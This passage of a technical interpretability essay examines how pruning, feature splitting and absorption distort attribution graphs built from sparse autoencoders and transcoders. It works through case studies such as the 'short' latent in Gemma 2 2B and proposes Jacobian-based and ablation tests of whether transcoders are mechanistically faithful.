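Pruning also removes the guarantee that a target's edges add up to its preactivation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the two-step method to image-generation models, points out that the dropped nodes and edges had nonzero weights. In that work, pruning cut the number of edges about tenfold and raised the mean relative error in these sums by about 4 percentage points. This average increase is modest, but the error can grow much more where two inputs have opposite signs. If pruning removes the −2 edge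 in the example above, the remaining edges add up to 4 instead of 2.

### One contribution split over several latents

Splitting, by contrast, makes a contribution look less important. Suppose one latent supplies 30% of a target's input and seven others supply 10% each. The 80% cut keeps the large one and five of the others. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits the large latent into five, all active on this prompt and each supplying 6%. The seven others now rank first and supply 70% of the total. Adding one of the five pieces brings this to 76%, and a second would exceed 80%, so the cut removes four of the pieces and keeps one as the smallest node in the graph.

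Because the algorithm recomputes the shares after removing nodes, the surviving piece supplies 8% of the visible input, although the whole group supplied 30%. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they calculate a graph's completeness score, so the score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from latents still in the graph. Pruning the other pieces therefore lowers the score, but readers can't tell from the score alone which contribution is missing.

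This kind of splitting occurs within single prompts. In the acronym graph, the "say D" group has six latents and the "say A" group has one. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case in rhyming. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with dedicated "-ent" rhyme latents. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule. Either way, pruning would divide the influence among these latents.

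A feature can also be split across prompts, with different latents active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no latent that was active on all of them. If only one narrow "say during" latent is active on a given prompt, its score there includes the whole contribution, so its rank falls only when someone averages scores over many prompts.

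A higher node threshold would keep more of the pieces, but the graph grows quickly. For another acronym prompt, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236 and its completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. A weaker sparsity penalty should also reduce the pressure towards absorption, but it makes the result depend more on how the pruning score treats overlapping latents.

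Another option is to give some latents just below the cut a second chance. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, argue that standard pruning assumes that importance is additive, and so misses latents that matter mainly in combination. They rank latents with a gradient-based score, then measure the synergy between a borderline latent b and a latent c that is safely above the cut:

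Syn(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c}),

where M is how much of the behaviour a set of latents restores. They take the median over eight such partners and raise b's score if the result is positive.

This helps latents that work only together, but not the five pieces above, whose contributions add, so their synergy is zero. Two latents that duplicate each other have negative synergy, which the method treats as zero to avoid ranking redundant latents even lower. The gains are also small. On a task of choosing the right name, reranking reduced the divergence between the pruned and original Llama 3.2 1B outputs from 1.33 to 1.22 with a budget of 50 latents, but made no difference with 200.

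### What the ablation tests can detect

Ameisen and colleagues ablated each latent separately on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A latent's influence best predicted the size of the change, followed by its direct edge to the answer and then its activation.

They also compared each latent's influence on later latents with the relative change in those latents' activations after the ablation. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two measures rank all pairs in the same order. Relatively few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

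This is decent evidence that influence ranks single latents sensibly, although freezing attention guarantees part of the agreement. But the test can't detect the distortions described above, because the scores in those examples agree with single ablations. Removing either latent in the chain stops the whole path, and both score 1. Removing one of five equal pieces has a fifth of the group's effect, and each piece has a fifth of the group's score. So even a perfect correlation wouldn't show how much an overlapping pair matters. To find out, researchers would have to ablate both latents together and compare the result with the pair's combined influence.

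Single ablations may also be a poor standard in redundant dictionaries. Chen and colleagues ranked latents by the effect of patching each one separately. On the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, going from 50 to 200 latents with this ranking reduced the divergence only from 1.26 to 1.22, while their gradient-based ranking reduced it from 1.33 to 0.85. They attribute the plateau to cross-layer transcoders being robust to the loss of one latent.

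*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes closer to the test needed for overlapping latents because it measures both a group's influence and the effect of ablating it. More influence flowed through the planning latents when a model correctly wrote "an" before a word like "accountant", and ablating the whole group hurt performance only on the "an" examples. The study doesn't compare the group's effect with the sum of its members' scores, so it doesn't show how much those scores overlap.

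### The algorithm in current tools

Open-source tools still use this algorithm. Hanna and colleagues built it into circuit-tracer, and its PyPI description, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists default thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. Decode Research's *Releases*, which covers versions up to 0.5.0 from April 2026, mentions no change to the pruning method. It reports a bug that had inflated the error nodes of some transcoders and their outgoing edges. Since each target's inputs must add up to 1, the oversized error edges would also have lowered the latents' shares in those graphs.

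The library also traces back from at most 7,500 latents by default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* chooses these by influence, so a low score can affect a latent before pruning begins.

Some researchers keep the score but change how they use it to prune. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* keeps the 10, 25 or 100 most influential latents at each token. A long chain at one token then can't displace latents at other tokens, but overlapping latents at the same token still compete for places. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead drops every edge below a fixed size. This avoids adding up scores along a chain, but it can remove a large contribution that is split across several edges. For example, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps a single edge of 0.9 but removes the same contribution split into three edges of 0.3.

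*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also uses the scores to detect reasoning errors. It trains a classifier on properties of pruned graphs, including the number of nodes and their mean influence. Double counting does not necessarily make the classifier less accurate, because the same dictionary produces the graphs for correct and incorrect steps. But it makes the classifier harder to interpret, because a higher mean influence could come from a longer chain of overlapping latents or from a real difference in how the model reasons.

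## How absorption puts exceptions into a circuit

Suppose a researcher traces how a model names the first letter of "sand", "silver" and "stone", and in all three graphs the general S latent feeds "say S". The researcher could summarize these graphs by saying that the S latent drives the answer S. In the graph for "short", though, a latent for that specific word may appear in place of the general one. The model still answers S, so the researcher can't detect this exception from the output.

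Ameisen and colleagues point out that attribution graphs contain only active latents by default, so a graph doesn't show when a latent should have fired but didn't. They give the example of a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", which someone looking at its strongest examples would probably label "U.S. cities".

To find latents whose inactivity matters, they suggest comparing pairs of prompts and looking at every latent that is active on at least one of them. They had suppressed latents in mind, but the method should also work for absorption. Comparing "short" with "shirt" would reveal that the S latent is inactive on "short", unless it is also inactive on "shirt".

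Adding the silent latent to the graph by hand could mislead readers, though. Under full absorption its encoder reads g − w, so on "short" it receives +1 from the letter direction g and −1 from the word direction w. The model then appears to inhibit "starts with S" on "short", but the inhibition exists only in the dictionary's encoder.

### The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues found such an exception in Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts give a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. They score the answer by the logit of the correct letter (the model's raw score for it) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

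They also trained a linear probe to find the "starts with S" direction without relying on the SAE. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the word's token to predict whether the word starts with S. Its weights give a direction p for the concept.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to be the general latent for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of words it fires on that start with S) and recall (the share of S-words it fires on), was 0.81 out of 1. In a sample prompt with several S-words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. The information that "short" starts with S was still present, since the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it.

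Latent 1085 doesn't look much like a letter latent. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with p, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, which must therefore be around 0.6. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, presumably compared with latent 6510 on other words, since 6510 doesn't fire on "short". It therefore writes about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 usually does (5 × 0.12 = 0.6).

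In the simplified coding g + w, the letter and the word contribute equally, which would give a cosine similarity of 0.71. This latent's similarity is 0.12, so the part of its output perpendicular to p is about eight times as long as the part along p. Someone labelling the latent would write "short" and have little reason to mention the letter.

The researchers then ablated each latent at the word's token, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error so that inserting the SAE didn't change the model's output. Ablating latent 1085 changed the score by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

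This shows that the "short" latent matters but not why. The model might use the latent to recognise the word and then look up its spelling in a later layer. To rule this out, the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction d before the ablation:

d′ = d − (d·p)p,

where p has length one. The ablation now deleted everything the latent wrote except its S component, and the large effect disappeared. So on this prompt the model was using the S component of the "short" latent, and the rest of what the latent wrote made no significant difference.

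This is very direct evidence for absorption, but it comes from one word in one SAE. The control also depends on the probe, because anything else the model stores along p stays in place with the letter.

In another experiment, they tried to make the model name a wrong first letter by setting the true letter's latent to zero and the new letter's latent to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but it succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive doesn't remove the original letter. The experiment doesn't establish that absorption was the cause, and the results also varied with the pair of letters.

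### How often the general latent goes silent

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues define an absorption rate, which they calculate in four steps:

1. They train a probe that can use only k latents, and increase k one latent at a time. If the extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, it joins the letter's main latents. This prevents a harmless split, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", from counting as absorption.
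2. They collect the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. If a letter has more than 200 candidate words, they test a random 200.
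4. They divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the exact values don't seem to matter much. They report that F1 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05, similarity thresholds from 0 to 0.05, and lead thresholds from 0.5 to 3.0 would all work. The "short" latent passes easily, with a similarity of 0.12 and a lead of more than 5.

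The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in sparser SAEs, where fewer latents fired on each token. Both results fit the sparsity explanation of absorption. The rate varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that the researchers trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

A circuit built from a less sparse dictionary would have fewer exceptions, but its "starts with S" node would also fire on many words that start with other letters. Letter latents in sparse SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, so they missed many words but seldom fired on the wrong ones. In less sparse SAEs, they had high recall and low precision. None of the SAEs tested matched the ordinary probe.

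The absorption rate stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter from the word's token to the final token, where the model produces its answer. After that layer, ablating latents at the word's token has almost no effect on the answer, so no latent can pass the test's third step. Absorption may well continue in the later layers, but this test can't detect it.

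The rate is also likely to be too low in the layers where the metric works, because the metric misses two kinds of absorption. If two latents share the missing letter direction and each has an effect of 3, neither leads the other by the required 1.0, so the word isn't counted. The metric also excludes a word if the general latent fires even weakly, so it would record no absorption in the toy example of partial absorption, although the subcase latent was writing most of the general direction.

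Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, replace the ablation with a measure of what each latent writes. Let M be the amount of the probe direction that the main latents write on a word, and A the amount that other latents write, counting only positive contributions. If M is less than the amount in the model's own activation, the word's score is

absorption = A / (A + M).

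Otherwise the score is zero. If the general latent writes 0.2 and the "short" latent writes 0.8, the score is 0.8, whereas the original metric would give zero. The new score also works at every layer. Karvonen and colleagues inspected cases by hand and found that in some SAEs most absorption was partial, shared between several latents, or both. The original metric could therefore miss more absorption than it finds.

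However, the new score doesn't show whether the model uses what the absorbing latents contribute. With the benchmark's settings, it also counts every positive contribution, however small, so a large number of accidental overlaps could look like absorption. I trust it more for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many words have exceptions.

Its results still agree with the earlier ones. Across more than 200 SAEs, absorption increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and decreased when more latents could fire at once. The increase with size was small only for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together.

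Researchers still usually test for absorption using words' first letters. Cao and colleagues follow the original setup, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. Spelling is convenient because the right answer for each word is undisputed, but we can learn little from it about how often a latent for "deception" or "medical advice" has exceptions.

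### How averaging hides the exceptions

Researchers often want a circuit for a whole task instead of one prompt, so they average each latent's effect over many prompts and drop the latents with small averages. This can remove the latents that handle the exceptions.

Suppose the general latent raises the score for S by 1 on 80 of 100 words that start with S. It doesn't fire on the other 20, and a different subcase latent raises the score by 1 on each of those. Averaged over all 100 words, the general latent has an effect of 0.8 and each subcase latent has an effect of 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 keeps the general latent and drops all 20 subcase latents. The resulting circuit has a single node with a clear label and a large average effect, but it doesn't explain the score on the 20 words where the general latent doesn't fire.

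Lowering the threshold below 0.01 would bring the subcase latents back, but it would also include any latent that adds 0.01 on every prompt, perhaps because it slightly favours capital letters. Such a latent can have the same average effect as one that supplies the whole answer on a single word.

The result also depends on the choice of prompts. If "short" appeared in 10 of the 100 prompts, its latent would have an average effect of 0.1 and would pass the threshold. Two researchers who sampled different words could therefore disagree about whether this latent belongs in the circuit, even if they used the same model, dictionary and threshold.

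A researcher could instead keep every latent that has a large effect on at least one prompt. The circuit in the example would then have 21 nodes, and it would grow as the researcher tested new words. It would be more accurate but not very compact. Chanin and colleagues similarly warn that explaining a model's behaviour may take many more latents than people expect.

Counting how often a node appears has the same weakness as averaging. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, find a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then keep the units that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. On the 100 S-words, a 50% threshold would keep the general latent and drop the exceptions. An 85% threshold would also drop the general latent, which appears on only 80 words, and leave an empty circuit.

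With a requirement of 50%, the shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons. SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B were more consistent than neurons on five of six tasks but far less consistent than heads and blocks.

The 3.9% figure makes the neuron circuits look worse than they are. Each example's circuit contained the top 10% of the model's neurons, more than 20,000, and many of them probably contributed very little. Ablating the few shared neurons still substantially reduced performance on most tasks.

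Still, neurons are part of the model itself, and dictionary training doesn't determine what they respond to, so absorption can't explain why different examples use different neurons. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) similarly find that circuits differ from prompt to prompt even within one fixed task, using a method that traces signals through attention heads without SAEs. Some of the exceptions in latent circuits may therefore come from the model, in which case a perfect dictionary would show them too.

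Reading graphs for single prompts avoids the averaging, but a small sample of graphs may not include an exception. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with an S latent that fails on 5% of S-words. If a researcher traces ten randomly chosen S-words, the chance of seeing no exception is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if the latent fails on 20% of S-words, the chance is about 11%.

Rewording a prompt is an even weaker check. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes 97 entities, writes five differently worded prompts for each that all call for the same answer, and compares the latents in the resulting graphs. The latents' activation patterns were very stable, scoring above 0.90 in every domain. This suggests that wording has little effect on them, but each set of five prompts is about the same entity. Five ways of asking for the first letter of "short"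 could all activate the "short" latent without revealing that the general latent fails on that word, so finding exceptions requires changing the word.

### Latents for single names and for "during"

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) provides a real example of averaging. Munigety studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9 at the final token, using 2,000 prompts with 16 names.

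Every name had at least one latent that fired strongly when that name was the answer and weakly or not at all when it was the repeated name. Munigety ablated the ten most selective latents one at a time and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. This difference fell by 0.67 on average on prompts where the latent's name was the answer, and hardly changed on other prompts.

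If the 16 names are equally common, an effect of 0.67 on one name averages to about 0.04 over all prompts. The average logit difference was 3.71 before any ablation, so this is a change of about 1%. A researcher using the previous example's threshold of 0.05 would discard the latent. The measured drop for the first latent was larger, at 0.11, but still only 3%.

A latent like this only partly explains the model's output, even on its own name. Ablating fifteen name latents together reduced the average difference from 3.71 to 3.33 and left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so the model must have other ways of finding the name.

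The effects also varied a good deal between names:

| Latent's name | Activation when the name is the answer, relative to when it is repeated | Drop in logit difference on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | 18.8 times | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 times | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 times | 0.97 |
| Eve | 165.2 times | 0.30 |
| Sid | 321.5 times | 0.34 |

The latents for Eve and Sid look like the cleanest name detectors, but they had the smallest effects of the ten. Across all ten, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. Ten latents are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a latent can be very selective without being very important.

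When Munigety rewrote the prompts as "it was Tom who handed a ball to", the same latents still fired strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The node would still appear in the graph with the same label, despite having only about half the effect.

Munigety tested eight names that were not in the SAE's training prompts, and none of the ten original latents was the strongest for any of them. One latent dominated for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. A circuit built from the original ten latents would have left out the strongest latent for all eight names.

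These three latents might be general name latents with exceptions for names that have their own latent, which would be a form of absorption. They might also be broader latents produced by feature splitting. Checking whether they fail to activate on the 16 training names when those names are the answer would be one way to tell. Either way, each latent covers only some of the names, so averaging makes its effect look small.

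A similar question arises in a much larger dictionary, where the twelve "during" prompts had no latent in common. A circuit limited to latents common to all twelve would have no "say during" node, although the model output "during" every time.

Ameisen and colleagues treat this as splitting, and report that latents seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might therefore contain a broader "during" latent, but it would capture less of what the model does. Absorption could also be involved, since either could explain why no latent covers all twelve prompts. A latent active on eleven of the twelve would suggest a general latent with one exception, while four latents active on three prompts each would look more like splitting.

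Ameisen and colleagues' supernodes help with a single graph but make graphs harder to compare, because different features in a supernode may be active on different prompts.

### Exceptions that absorption may not explain

A small experiment on words starting with E suggests that absorption accounts for only some of the exceptions. It used Chanin and colleagues' task and score on 5,000 prompts, with a 16,000-latent SAE on layer 5 of Gemma 2B. The experimenters estimated each latent's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score would change for a small change in that activation.

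On average, two latents contributed about ten times as much as any other. A sparse circuit for the task would probably contain just these two. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a latent outside the pair contributed the most.

If absorption were responsible, that outside latent should be writing the general "starts with E" direction, so its decoder direction should overlap with those of the main latents. The experimenters looked for a cosine similarity above 0.025 with at least one of the two. Only 6% of the exceptions met this threshold, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the SAE. The latents that took over were less likely to be similar to the main ones than a randomly chosen latent, which is surprising if absorption is the usual cause.

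The test differs slightly from Chanin and colleagues' check, which compares an absorbing latent with the probe direction, not with the main latents. The "short" case gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Latent 1085 had a similarity of 0.12 with the probe, and latent 6510 had about 0.6. If the two latents overlap only along the probe direction, their similarity to each other is 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.07, which easily passes the test.

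Chanin and colleagues say that most absorbing latents have a similarity of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. For a latent at 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.03, just above the cutoff. A small negative overlap elsewhere could push such a latent below the cutoff, so the test probably misses some absorption, but it seems unlikely to miss enough to explain why 94% of the exceptions failed.

Alternatively, the model might have a second route to the letter. The "Env" latent might write only the identity of the token, and a later layer might then compute the first letter from it. The gradient includes effects that pass through later layers, so this latent could have a large contribution without writing any of the E direction. The exception would then come from the model's computation, and training a dictionary without absorption wouldn't remove it.

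The experimenters suggest that the outside latents may be backups, which promote E when the main latents don't. They also consider a kind of absorption that affects what latents do to the output instead of when they fire, but point out that the sparsity penalty doesn't favor it.

The 20% can't be read as an absorption rate, because absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense requires the main latents to be silent, and here they may have been active but contributed less than another latent. The experimenters also inferred the two-latent circuit from the average contributions and didn't run it separately, so the result doesn't show that the circuit gives the wrong answer on a fifth of prompts. The result covers only one letter, one layer and one SAE, and it relies on gradient estimates, which can be inaccurate when a latent's effect isn't linear.

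The projection control from the "short" case could resolve much of this. For each prompt where the main latents do not activate, a researcher could remove the E direction from the top latent's decoder direction and then ablate what remains. If the effect disappears, as it did for "short", the latent was supplying the letter, and absorption is the likely explanation. If the effect remains, the model must be getting the letter from something else that the latent writes.

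## Subcase paths that exist only in the replacement model

A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs on all the training data without computing them the same way. A graph may therefore contain a path from the word "short" to the answer S even if the model only has a general rule for first letters.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that this became a serious problem when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so a poor choice of latents makes the description harder to use but doesn't misstate how the model computed anything. A transcoder stands in for a layer's computation, and it is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as that layer.

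### A transcoder that memorises one data point

Olah's example, offered as a rough preliminary experiment, is a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It has two ReLU neurons for each number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the network's neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one fixed point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When it made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder learned an extra latent that adds

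p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ scales the latent's response and b sets its threshold.

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. The latent then fires only when the first three numbers add up to more than 2. On p its activation is 1 and it writes (1, 1, 1), which is the right answer. The three ordinary latents for these numbers have rotated so that they don't fire on p. This leaves one latent active instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

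This looks a lot like absorption, since the general latents now have an exception at p. But the resulting graph is also causally wrong, because it contains a path from x₂ through the new latent to the first output, y₁, and x₂ has no effect on y₁ in the real network.

The outputs still match on most of the data because the first three numbers are rarely all large except on p. The rotated latents make mistakes only on unusual inputs. For example, a latent that reads x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ correctly gives 1 on (1, 0, 0) and stays off on p. It gives ½ on (1, 1, 0), where the network gives 1, but such inputs add little to the average error if most numbers are zero.

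Olah found that these latents appear when the number of times the point repeats, multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, is large enough. A common word like "short" could plausibly repeat often enough. But language models probably memorise some of their training data, and a latent for a memorised text would be correct. So we can't tell from a latent's narrowness alone whether the model has a matching path.

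### Comparing responses to small changes

To detect memorisation in the toy model, Olah takes what a latent f writes on p and calculates

m(f, p) = ReLU(y_f(p)·p̂ − max y_f(p)·eⱼ).

Here p̂ is p scaled to length one, eⱼ is the unit vector for coordinate j, and the maximum is over the first three coordinates. The extra latent writes (1, 1, 1), so it scores √3 − 1, or 0.73. An ordinary latent that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero. The score only works if the researcher already knows which point to test, so it would be hard to use on a language model.

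The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes for a small change in each input, is more useful. The two computations agree at p but respond differently if x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01 there. The real network raises only y₁, while the extra latent raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ by 0.01 each (with λ at 1 and the ordinary latents still off).

Olah therefore adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing it in full would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both matrices by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the extra latent, although the three ordinary latents stayed slightly rotated.

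A transcoder could still match the Jacobian artificially by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents would barely activate, so they would add little to the sparsity penalty, but they could change the Jacobian a lot. An exact match may not be desirable anyway. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian contains small components for those other things, and a clean explanation should leave them out.

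### What the Jacobians of real transcoders show

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* discusses a possible case of this when models add numbers. The paper's transcoders learned latents for very specific sums, such as numbers ending in 6 plus numbers ending in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can do the arithmetic. If so, the graph contains many subcase paths in place of one general mechanism. In an 18-layer model, the transcoder's Jacobian also seemed to match the MLP's less well as the dictionary grew.

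In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians, where 1 would be a perfect match. Latents that resemble single MLP neurons accounted for almost all of it. The other latents alone gave a similarity of only about 0.05.

The score of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds, because much of the shortfall probably comes from what the transcoder leaves out rather than from paths it adds. The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents, so a sparse transcoder can't reproduce the MLP's full Jacobian. In late layers, even the MLP's own most active neurons, which don't come from a learned dictionary, only matched or somewhat exceeded the transcoder's score.

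I find the 0.05 more worrying, because narrow concepts tend to belong to latents that don't resemble neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that responds to it. They found a matching transcoder latent for 75.6% of the phrases and a matching neuron for almost none. They are unsure whether the model itself represents such concepts.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids that uncertainty by using a model whose true units are known. Its transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with a normalised error of 0.01, but the directions its latents wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. An SAE did much worse, at 0.465. The transcoder result shows that very accurate outputs can come from units that differ noticeably from the true ones.

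### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a small network that the researchers built by hand. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

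where every input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1. The other two do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It therefore outputs 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

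The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs perfectly. The per-layer version kept the model's two steps. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer version stopped using second-layer latents. Instead, four of its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs that makes the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The replacement therefore has four subcase latents where the original model has one neuron for the general condition.

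The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases less when an active latent writes to another layer than when a second latent activates. If the penalty only counts active latents, the extra write adds nothing. Other versions scale the penalty by the length of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors. The penalty is then √2, or about 1.41, for one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, and 2 for two separate latents that each write to one layer. For ten layers, the penalties are about 3.16 and 10.

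Adding up the lengths separately would remove the discount by penalizing the two options equally, but it would give the transcoder no positive reason to keep the intermediate step. It also gives a worse trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents than the joined version, according to an earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal. When Jakob Hansen tried separate lengths on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, the spread of active latents across layers hardly changed. The discount is therefore probably not the whole explanation for why so many latents are active in early layers.

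### Different explanations of the same prediction

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had roughly the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while contributions from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth.

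Both results fit the lookup-table theory, but they also fit cross-layer transcoders working as intended. If several layers only amplify the same information, one early latent should replace the whole chain. Shabalin and Piotrowski's preliminary finding that latents which write more to later layers look less like single neurons also fits both explanations, since a feature that several layers build together wouldn't look like any one neuron.

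A more revealing example is the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contains latents that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs, which suggests that general grammar and some memorised information combine to produce the word. The cross-layer graph also has a "say sell" group, but connects it mostly to token latents in the first two layers, which looks like pure memorisation.

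The researchers tested whether the verb latents were general. The latents fired at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and in none of 20 controls. Pushing them in the negative direction changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The original model therefore responds to what these latents write, and this response isn't specific to the MIT licence.

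This makes the per-layer explanation more believable but doesn't prove it. Later layers could respond to the verb direction when a researcher adds it even if the model didn't rely on it for the memorised text. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph may be correct here and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. One reader objected that the example may show only that this transcoder missed a latent.

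Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar disagreement in their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions. They consider the omission unfaithful only to the extent that the interactions occur in the original model.

### Is generalisation a good enough test?

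When the researchers posted their Boolean example online, one reader asked for inputs on which the cross-layer version gives the wrong output. The reader suggested trying values other than +1 and −1, and said that faithfulness is about generalising to inputs outside the training data.

One of the researchers agreed that the experiment would be useful, but said that two circuits can behave identically on every input and still work differently. For example, one model might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

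The Boolean example itself shows how hard it can be to find such an input. Suppose the four lookup latents are

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3),

with one latent for each choice of signs, and their sum is the final answer. The trained transcoder needn't have exactly these weights, but it could. This sum equals the network's output on all 16 training inputs, and also whenever every input lies anywhere between −1 and 1. Testing a = 0.5, as the reader's suggestion would allow, reveals nothing. The two do differ further out: on a = 0, b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0.

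A much easier way to tell the real network from the lookup table is to take an input where both pairs differ and set the four intermediate neurons to zero before the second layer uses them. The real network's output falls from 1 to 0, but the lookup table still gives 1 because it doesn't use those neurons. I think this also narrows the disagreement, because a circuit that predicts the wrong result here has failed to generalise, though to a new internal state rather than a new input.

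### Observations that would separate the two

For "short", a researcher could change the input to the original MLP layer and measure how much of the "starts with S" direction the layer writes. As before, g is the letter direction and w is the word direction in that input. Suppose the transcoder contains a latent that reads w and writes the "starts with S" direction.

| Change to the layer's input | The model has only the word path | The dictionary added the word path, and the model uses g |
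|---|---|---|
| Reduce w, keep g | S output falls | S output stays the same |
| Reduce g, keep w | S output stays the same | S output falls |

If the output falls in both cases, the model uses both directions and the graph should include both. For small changes, this test is the Jacobian comparison restricted to two directions, so it takes little enough compute to run on individual latents. It requires good estimates of g and w, since removing w would also remove part of the letter if the two overlap.

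For a path that skips layers, the equivalent test is to block the connection between the layers. If an early layer and a later one add the S direction independently, the later layer's contribution should remain when it can't read what the early layer wrote. If the later layer computes S from something the early layer wrote, its contribution should disappear. Ablating a neuron in one of the layers can't distinguish these cases, because the output could fall in either.

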